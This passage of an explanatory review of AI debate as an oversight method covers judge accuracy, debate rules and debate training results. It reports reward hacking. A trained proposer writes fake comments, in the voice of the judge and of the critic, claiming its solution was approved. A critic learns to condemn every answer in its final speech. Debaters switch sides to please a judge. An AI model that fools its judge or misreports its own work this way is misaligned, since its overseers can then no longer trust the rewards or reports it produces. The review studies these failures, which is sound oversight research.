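| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

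On code and logic, three of the five pairs scored 14.0 to 15.7 macro-F1 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Their accuracy was 7.6 points higher on code and about 11 points higher on logic. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions under debate than under consultancy, without rejecting many more right ones. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards the model for producing them. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. On its own, it rejected too many right solutions, and the critic's opening mainly persuaded it to accept them.

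In mathematics, debate clearly beat consultancy in two of the three pairs, but consultancy was a weak baseline, since it did worse in all three than showing the judge the solution alone. With gpt-oss, the judge did only as well after a full debate as it did with no speeches. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that hearing a solution defended made judges agree with wrong answers.

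The answer keys in mathematics are also a problem, because the datasets check only the final answer. The May paper left mathematics out for this reason. In one debate, the critic accepted an unproved step that the whole solution depended on, but the final number happened to be right. Scoring by the answer key would have given the critic full marks even though it had not checked that step.

### When the critic is a better judge than the judge

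Elasky and colleagues explain the different results across their pairs by how well the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Debate helped when the critic did this better than the judge did from the solution alone. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at it than its judge, and the critic in the weaker Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

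Debate can fail even when checking a solution is easier than finding one, an advantage that oversight proposals often rely on. Every debater was better at checking than solving, including in the pairs where debate failed. They solved 60% to 74% of problems and correctly judged 76% to 91% of solutions. The judge can check solutions too, sometimes as well as the critic.

A stronger judge should therefore gain less from debate. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had debated. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score after debate barely changed, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

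Debate's advantage also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own example. The 35B judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. A simpler prompt raised its score after consultancy to 0.774 and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. About half of the original advantage had come from instructions that made the judge worse when it had no critic. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.12). However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often gave verdicts in a form the software couldn't read.

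The gains don't seem to come just from more computing power. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges two independent consultants instead of one on the programming problems, the 35B judge didn't clearly improve, and the 4B judge got worse by 5.6 points.

A better critic helps only if the judge can use its arguments well. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges had done this at least 91% of the time in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did it 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The 4B Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate.

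But even the judges who wrote out a check may have been following the critic. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. According to the June post, the 35B Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it should have caught that it did catch, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's ability and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

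The two explanations are hard to separate with so few pairs. In both code pairs where debate failed, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also checked less. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might also explain the result.

### Later speeches added nothing

In the successful pairs on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest producing rewards with less compute by generating an answer, asking an independent critic to check it once, and showing the answer and the critique to the judge.

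This agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found when they cut debates from three rounds to one. The result fits poorly with the theory that debate works by narrowing a dispute over many turns until the judge can settle it. Narrowing doesn't seem to have helped here. But these debaters could say whatever they liked in each speech, and nobody had trained them to narrow the dispute. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses how far this kind of unstructured debate can go.

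### Is it still debate?

A commenter named Julian, who had worked on earlier adversarial debates, raised two objections under the June post. One was that the scoring metric, macro-F1, favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so debate might score higher even if both judges were guessing.

Elasky and colleagues answered this well. They calculated what random guessers would score if they approved solutions as often as the 35B Qwen judge did on the programming problems. The guessers would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, whereas the judge's actual scores differed by 14. They also used Youden's J, which adds the share of right solutions approved to the share of wrong ones rejected and subtracts 1, so that guessing scores 0. On this measure, debate still had a significant advantage in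 five of the eight programming and mathematics pairings. The scoring makes the gains look bigger than plain accuracy would, but it didn't create them.

The other objection was that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an opponent. Julian wrote that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, and that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They had chosen the format to make a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they plan to train models both in this format and in zero-sum debates.

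Julian's objection limits what the result can show. The original case for debate depends on an opponent with a reason to expose lies. Here, the critic was a model giving its honest opinion, as far as anyone could tell, and the judge did well by following it. A critic arguing for a wrong verdict could easily mislead a judge who follows critics. The experiment does show that a second opinion from a strong model can make a weak model's rewards more accurate, which is useful whether or not it counts as debate.

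Another commenter pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they might understand each other unusually well or miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second was more likely and said they would test pairing a judge and critic from different families.

### What the successes have in common

AI judges have gained most from debate when the debaters had something the judge lacked and could present it in a form the judge could check. In the reading tasks, this was a quotation that software had matched to the hidden article. In the programming and logic tasks, it was a failing input or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Debate can help even when the gap in ability is very large. Gemini 3 Flash could solve one in eight of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but with a critic it judged solutions to them better than any other judge in the study.

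The failures occurred on both sides of this range. Gemini Pro 1.5 and gpt-oss-20B were already about as good at judging as the models meant to help them. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B seem to have been too weak to use the help. The larger AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, which probably had most of the facts already, also gave mixed results. Debate did the most damage when both debaters were wrong and the judge treated one of them as right.

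Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check two things before using debate to produce rewards. The critic should be better than the judge at judging solutions, and the judge should actually check the critic's claims. This is sensible for code, where tests can supply the right answers. For research plans or long-term decisions, there are few trustworthy answers to compare against, so developers would have to run the check on similar but easier problems and hope that the critic's advantage carries over.

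## Which rules let a judged debate choose between answers?

How often the judge picks the right answer depends partly on the debate's rules, such as who chooses the sides, how many answers the judge compares and who speaks last.

### Who chooses the sides

Assigning sides makes accuracy easy to measure, but it can make wrong answers look easier to catch than they are. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer themselves than against consultants told to defend one. They suspect this is because models mostly choose wrong answers on hard questions, whereas experimenters assign them on easy and hard questions alike.

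In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defended the answer that the same model preferred when simply asked the question, and the opponent defended the other answer. The researchers could reuse the assigned debates by looking up which side the model would have picked. For open consultancy, they kept the sessions in which the consultant argued for its preferred answer. The preferred answer was right for 88% of the reading questions with a hidden article, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

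Consultants who had chosen the wrong answer convinced judges about as easily as those who had chosen the right one. In open debate, judges were much less likely to accept a protagonist's wrong choice, but also somewhat less likely to accept a right one, so debate didn't raise accuracy overall. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

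Lower judge accuracy doesn't necessarily count against debate, because a less accurate judge can give a better training signal. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer will be right 84 times, but will reward the 16 wrong answers as much as the right ones, so training can't teach the model to avoid them. Now suppose that, with an opponent present, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The judge is right only about 79 times, but right answers are now more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones.

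Only one side could choose its answer in these debates. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, even if they choose the same answer, as Irving and colleagues had originally proposed. For example, suppose a win is worth one point, debaters who give the same answer get half a point each, and the judge prefers the truth to a certain falsehood 80% of the time. If both debaters tell the falsehood, one of them can raise its expected score from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching to the truth. If both tell the truth, a debater that switches to the falsehood lowers its expected score from 0.5 to 0.2.

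But if the judge prefers the truth only 30% of the time on some question, a debater who switches to the falsehood has an expected score of 0.7. Free choice of answers therefore rewards honesty only on questions where the judge is right more than half the time. A judge who is right 80% of the time on average may still be wrong nearly every time on some questions, and debaters who can recognise them will do best by lying.

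### Do debaters argue for what they believe?

Debate experiments usually treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a debater may sincerely believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure belief separately. They asked four models for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

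In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side. The description was written to suggest that the judge disagreed with the model. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that seemed to suit the judge. Without such a description, they rarely chose a side they had earlier disagreed with. Letting debaters choose their side therefore doesn't ensure that they argue for what they believe, at least when they know something about the judge.

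The judge never received these personalities and was told to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinions. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge may have favored the same answers as the debaters. Many of the dilemmas have an answer that most chat models would give, such as not cheating in an online exam. A debater arguing for an answer the judge already favored would win more often without arguing any better. The judge did seem to have firm preferences. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

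The comparison of individual arguments also fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own opinion, and rated the arguments against that opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If belief made models argue better, we'd expect the opposite. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debaters' beliefs help a judge find the truth.

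### One proposal or two

A judge can compare two answers, as in the original game, or rule on one, as in a debate between a proposer and a critic. Comparing two answers can be easier than judging one. The judge of the holiday debate might know that Bali is better than Alaska without knowing whether Bali is the best choice. Seeing a correct answer may also help the judge notice what is wrong with the other one.

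Kenton and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 while training a model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, a weaker model read two solutions to the same problem and chose one as better. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that assessed a single solution. Kenton and colleagues concluded that comparison trained the model more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, which depended on more than correctness.

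The reward rule helps explain this. Suppose a model solves 70% of its problems and its two attempts at each are independent. Both attempts will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. So in 58% of comparisons, one solution wins although neither is more correct, and the model learns from them only what kind of solution the judge likes. The share would be higher in reality, because two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

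The experiment shows that giving a judge a second answer differs from giving it an opponent's objections. It was preliminary and didn't include a critic, so it isn't evidence against debates between two proposals.

In the 2026 study's single-proposal format, the critic's reward was 1 − r if the proposer's was r, so a critic who saw a correct solution could score well only by misleading the judge. In a debate between two proposals, a debater who knows the right answer can always propose it, even if the opponent proposes it too.

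If both answers are wrong, a judge who has to choose between them will reward one, whereas a judge who evaluates each proposal on its own can reject both. But the option to reject is useful only if the judge takes it, and the judge in Elasky and Nakasako's programming debates seldom did.

Allowing draws might also help, because the judge could then decline to reward one bad answer over another. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary debate training and found that it did no better than training without a critic, and perhaps worse. They don't explain why. Draws may weaken the incentive that debate relies on, because a critic who expects to lose can accept a draw for half the reward instead of searching harder for an error.

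### Who speaks last

In a sequential debate, Alice speaks first in each round and Bob replies. Over three rounds, Bob can answer all three of her speeches, but she can answer only two of his, so his last speech could contain a false claim that she has no chance to correct. In a simultaneous debate, both write each speech without seeing the other's speech for that round. This treats them equally, although both final speeches go unanswered.

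Carro and colleagues found a clear advantage for the second speaker. They paired four models in all six ways and ran 290 sequential debates for each pair, alternating which model opened. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were about equally accurate with sequential and simultaneous turns. The two results are compatible. If the honest side speaks second in half of the debates, a judge's preference for the last speaker helps it in those debates and hurts it in the rest, so average accuracy may barely change. Speaking order may also matter more in moral dilemmas, where the judge has less to base a decision on than in questions with a right answer.

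Alternating the order doesn't help when one role always speaks last. If every debate ends with the critique, any advantage of speaking last goes to the critic, and the judge will reject too many good proposals. Adding a rebuttal gives that advantage to the proposer instead. Simultaneous closing speeches would avoid both problems, but each side could then save a new false claim for the end.

### More than two answers

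The simplest way to choose among several candidate answers is a knockout tournament. Suppose there are four candidates, one of them true, and the judge picks the true answer in 80% of its debates against a false one. The true answer must win a semi-final and a final, so its chance of being chosen is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With eight candidates and three rounds, the chance falls to 51%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes in the two rounds are independent. If the judge is fooled on the same questions in both rounds, perhaps because it doesn't understand the topic, the true answer survives 80% of the time. If the judge would never be fooled in both rounds on the same question, the true answer survives only 60% of the time.

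Holding more debates doesn't necessarily help. The four answers form six pairs, so one could debate every pair and choose the answer with the most wins. If the judge's mistakes are independent, false answers beat each other half the time, and a random draw breaks ties, the true answer is chosen 64% of the time, the same as in the knockout, which takes three debates.

One could also judge each answer separately and choose at random among those the judge approves. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time:

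| Method | True answer chosen | False answer chosen | Nothing chosen | Nothing chosen if all four are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate verdicts | 59% | 31% | 10% | 41% |

The knockout selects the true answer slightly more often when there is one among the candidates. Separate verdicts are safer when every candidate may be false, because a knockout among four false answers always produces a false winner. This comparison assumes that both judges are 80% accurate, although in practice one task may be harder than the other.

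### Asking the judge again

One way to improve a knockout is to collect several verdicts on each debate and go with the majority. If the judge's mistakes are random, using three verdicts instead of one raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the true answer's chance of surviving two rounds from 64% to 80%.

But a judge may make the same mistake every time it reads a debate. Suppose half of its errors are of this kind, so that in 10% of debates it always prefers the falsehood, and in the rest it is right eight times out of nine. The table shows how often the true answer survives two rounds, with mistakes in one round independent of mistakes in the other:

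| The judge's mistakes | One vote per debate | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 64% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Half random, half repeated every time | 64% | 76% | 81% |
| All repeated every time | 64% | 64% | 64% |

In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from the same judge model and used the average as the reward. Without a critic, the reward still rose while the accuracy of the model being trained fell. That model had found solutions that fooled the judge on most votes.

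Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and the errors suggest that repeated votes would correct some mistakes but not others. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Another reading might well catch some of these errors. More votes would help little with seven of the other 12 debates, which were about common misconceptions. In six of those seven, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a convenient interpretation. In the seventh, nobody could have settled the matter without outside information.

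Changing the conditions between votes can reveal biases that repeating the same vote doesn't. Suppose a judge always favours whichever argument it reads first. Ten votes on the same transcript will all agree, but reversing the order of the two sides will change the verdict. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each debate in both orders for this reason. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had such biases, more so in debate than in other formats. However, using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, so they concluded that randomising the order was enough.

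Swapping the order of the speeches works only in simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, each speech replies to the one before, so the swapped transcript wouldn't make sense. A different judge model could also help if it doesn't share the first judge's errors.

### Letting the models settle their dispute

In all these formats, the debaters are opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a cooperative alternative based on human mediation. A weak judge may be unable to referee an argument between two experts, so the models try to narrow or resolve it first:

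1. Two models independently answer a multiple-choice question. If their answers differ, they continue.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each point.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains its updated reasoning.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 up to five times, stopping if they agree.
5. The judge reads their final positions. It can accept or overrule an agreement, or choose between the answers if they still differ.

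The aim is to find the crux, the point that the disagreement depends on. One question is how to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and which intermediate result is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and at one point offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. The crux is whether GPT-4o's calculation uses all four numbers. Even a judge who can't solve the puzzle can see that it uses only three. An ordinary debate on this puzzle was decided on the same point, and the judge chose the right answer.

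The experiment used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level problems. On each, exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the table gives the average percentage of right answers:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
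| Models argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average. The gain was 21.3 points for the second pair of models and 4.3 for the first.

Debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two original answers was always right, so a coin toss between them would have been right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the judge was after a debate. The judges also did better when the two models argued separately than when they debated. With GPT-4o and Claude, separate arguments also beat disagreement resolution. Always trusting the stronger model would have worked best on average, but in practice one might not know which model is stronger. When the researchers balanced the questions so that each model was right about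 half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The judge contributed very little. It was supposed to check the crux, but the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, so there was usually no dispute left to settle. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreements it saw. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models converged on the right answer.

The models weren't very good at knowing when to give way. The paper reports how often each model kept or changed its answer, and from this we can work out how often it gave up right and wrong answers when it had the chance:

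| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always gave way, whether it was right or wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most discerning about when to give way, which helps explain why its pair did better. The models' stated confidence was also a weak sign of error. The paper converts high confidence to a probability of 75% and measures the squared error, so a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual scores were 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones, so the models were often about as confident in their mistakes as in their right answers.

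Disagreement resolution assumes that the models cooperate by following the instructions, reasoning reliably and trying to find the truth together. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that debate is similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution. A dishonest model would usually have had little trouble getting GPT-4o to abandon a right answer, and then nobody would have defended that answer to the judge. In a debate, GPT-4o would have had to keep defending it, so the judge would at least have heard both sides.

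Cooperation also seems to help less as judges improve. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for stronger judges, who can follow an argument and are worse off when the models settle it beforehand.

The experiment also left out every question on which the two models gave the same wrong answer from the start. Disagreement resolution doesn't apply when the models agree, but a critic with a reason to attack their answer might still find the mistake.

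## Does training models to win debates make their answers more accurate?

Training models to win debates can make their answers more accurate, at least in mathematics. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in August 2026, a model trained through debate reached a peak accuracy about two percentage points higher than the same model trained without an opponent. More importantly, its accuracy then held steady, whereas without an opponent it fell as the model learned to fool the judge. But opponents can also learn to fool judges, and the researchers got this result only after limiting how much the opponent could write.

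### What the training changes

In recent experiments, one model usually plays both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob. Training repeats five steps many thousands of times:

1. The model, as Alice, answers a question.
2. The same model, with different instructions, criticises the answer as Bob.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's answer is right.
4. Alice receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and Bob receives 1 − r.
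5. The training program adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely.

Since Bob isn't needed after training, Kenton and colleagues care mainly about whether he improves Alice's answers. They compare him to a motivated defence lawyer who makes the strongest case available, and they accept that he may lie.

Proposer accuracy, or how often Alice is right, is therefore the result that matters. Judge accuracy matters only because the judge's verdicts affect what Alice learns, and she can sometimes learn more from a less accurate judge.

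### What a judge rewards when nobody objects

Without an opponent, training can lead a judge to accept more answers without making more of them correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The model judged its own answers without seeing the answer key and learned to prefer the kind it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

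Accuracy was this low because Zhou required an answer format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right far more often, and the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points. Some narrowing of this gap is unavoidable as accuracy rises, because a judge can be too generous only towards wrong answers. If 80% of answers are right, the acceptance rate can be at most 20 points too high. The risk of overstating accuracy is therefore greatest on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

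Using more judges didn't solve the problem. When Zhou had judges from three model families assess the trained model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it, they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's worked much better. A judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while one that had to commit first accepted 1.2%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model had got wrong. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, so it needs another way to expose a convincing mistake.

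### Early training experiments

In the first attempts to train language models as debaters, researchers assigned each side an answer, so they could measure only how well the judge did. In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters built on its Claude 2 model to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Neither debater saw the other's argument. Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the researchers were also training the judge on the right answers. They found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

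Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the judge before the debater and then kept it fixed. Their debater, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, practised against copies of itself on the same dataset. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debater improved, but showed no such improvement when they trained a consultant instead.

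The debaters' rebuttals seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% after reading one consultant. With training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

In later work, the model proposes its own answer to each question. Elasky and colleagues showed that a critic can make a weak judge's rewards more accurate, but they didn't train a model on those rewards. The small models that Guan and Hou trained in prover-estimator debate hardly improved.

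### Selecting drafts as a substitute for training

Training a strong model is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to imitate the training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was right, with and without the critiques and rebuttals.

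The researchers could use these scores to calculate what would happen if the proposer drew several solutions and kept the one the judge rated highest. Drawing more solutions stands in for training longer. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, drawing n of them with replacement selects the solution at rank k with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten.

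The critic can do the same, keeping whichever critique lowers the judge's score most. Suppose the judge gives a polished but wrong solution a 90% chance of being right and a correct solution 80%. Without a critic, the proposer selects the wrong solution. If the most damaging critiques reduce these scores to 20% and 60%, the proposer selects the correct one.

Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions, consisting of programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The researchers excluded questions that Sonnet almost never got right and those it got right in more than 60% of its attempts. Without a critic, selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while making the judge more confident, as we would expect from judge hacking.

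Adding a critic reversed that decline. It also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs, but adding a rebuttal made those results worse. On programming and puzzles, a rebuttal raised accuracy further, and these gains were larger than those from giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate.

Using the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. One of the researchers reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques and rebuttals helped a lot, but picking the strongest helped very little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. This suggests that the benefit came more from hearing several objections than from facing an opponent that tried hard to win. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger opponent, and the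 ordinary critics may already have been good enough for these questions.

One published example shows how a stronger critique can sway a judge. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. Alice's program used a wrong formula, which gives 6 steps for a centre with two leaves. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique that also arrived at 6, but a 0% chance after a stronger critique that gave the true answer as 4.

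The correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches a leaf, and getting from there to the other leaf takes four more steps on average. The critic was right to reject the formula but made a mistake in its own counterexample. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it had no chance to check the sum. In real training, verdicts like this would reward critics for convincing numbers, whether or not the numbers were right.

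Best-of-N sampling can show only some of what training would do, because it selects from outputs the model already produces, one question at a time. Training can reinforce a trick that works on thousands of questions, so that the model uses it on all of them.

### A critic that condemned everything

Training did produce such a trick in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with theirs. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also trained the proposer without a critic and with rewards taken directly from the answer key.

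In the plotted runs, proposer accuracy rose under every method. It was higher with debate than with the judge alone and lower than with the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge made very few mistakes to begin with.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, even when it had found no error. In debates with four speeches, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Llama judge rejected more and more right answers, and its accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

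The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. Training compared the rewards for several attempts at the same question, so it could favor a right answer that the judge rejected only slightly less often than a wrong one. This stops working if the critic becomes good enough to win every time, because all of the proposer's attempts then earn the same reward and training can't favor the right ones.

Each curve in these plots comes from a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences. The researchers had also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They had not yet tested a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned, which would have shown whether training the critic helped.

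### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder questions. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they never updated. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for able school students. They trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test questions itself. The model's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

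Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique, and Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that she won. Both debaters could reason privately before writing. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. A separate run rewarded Alice using the answer key, to estimate how much better she could have become with perfect rewards.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test questions |
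|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

In unrounded figures, the answer key beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points (77.30 − 72.63), and debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63). Debate therefore recovered about 45% (2.11 ÷ 4.67) of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with the judge.

These peaks make the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to find when each run did best. Someone training a model to write research plans has no answer key, so they can't tell when to stop. In the baseline, accuracy declined after its peak while the rewards kept rising, but under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two points, and for tasks without an answer key they are surely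 right.

### Measuring whether the judge has been fooled

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance during training with the **Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC). It is 1 when the judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, and around 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The calculation uses the numbers of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

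MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is (70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20), or about 0.58. After more training, Alice learns to make wrong solutions convincing, and the judge accepts 73 right ones and 22 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.19. Like macro-F1, the MCC is low when a judge accepts nearly everything. It also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

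In the baseline, the MCC declined steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

The transcripts show that in the baseline, Alice learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who took no part in that version. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

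In one question, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Given only that letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so she counted only which of letters 1 to 7 might remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, and the total is 704. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which included invented comments that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge approved of her logic.

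A critic could have objected that letter 9 might already be finished. In a debate on another question, Alice claimed a minimum value that depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots. Bob pointed out that the equation has only one real root at that value, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

Tricks like the invented comments are especially harmful because they carry over easily to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the questions, rewards from the answer key improved much less on new questions than on the training questions. The gap was much smaller for rewards from the judge. This may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across many questions, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on nearly any question.

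### Why Bob needed a word limit

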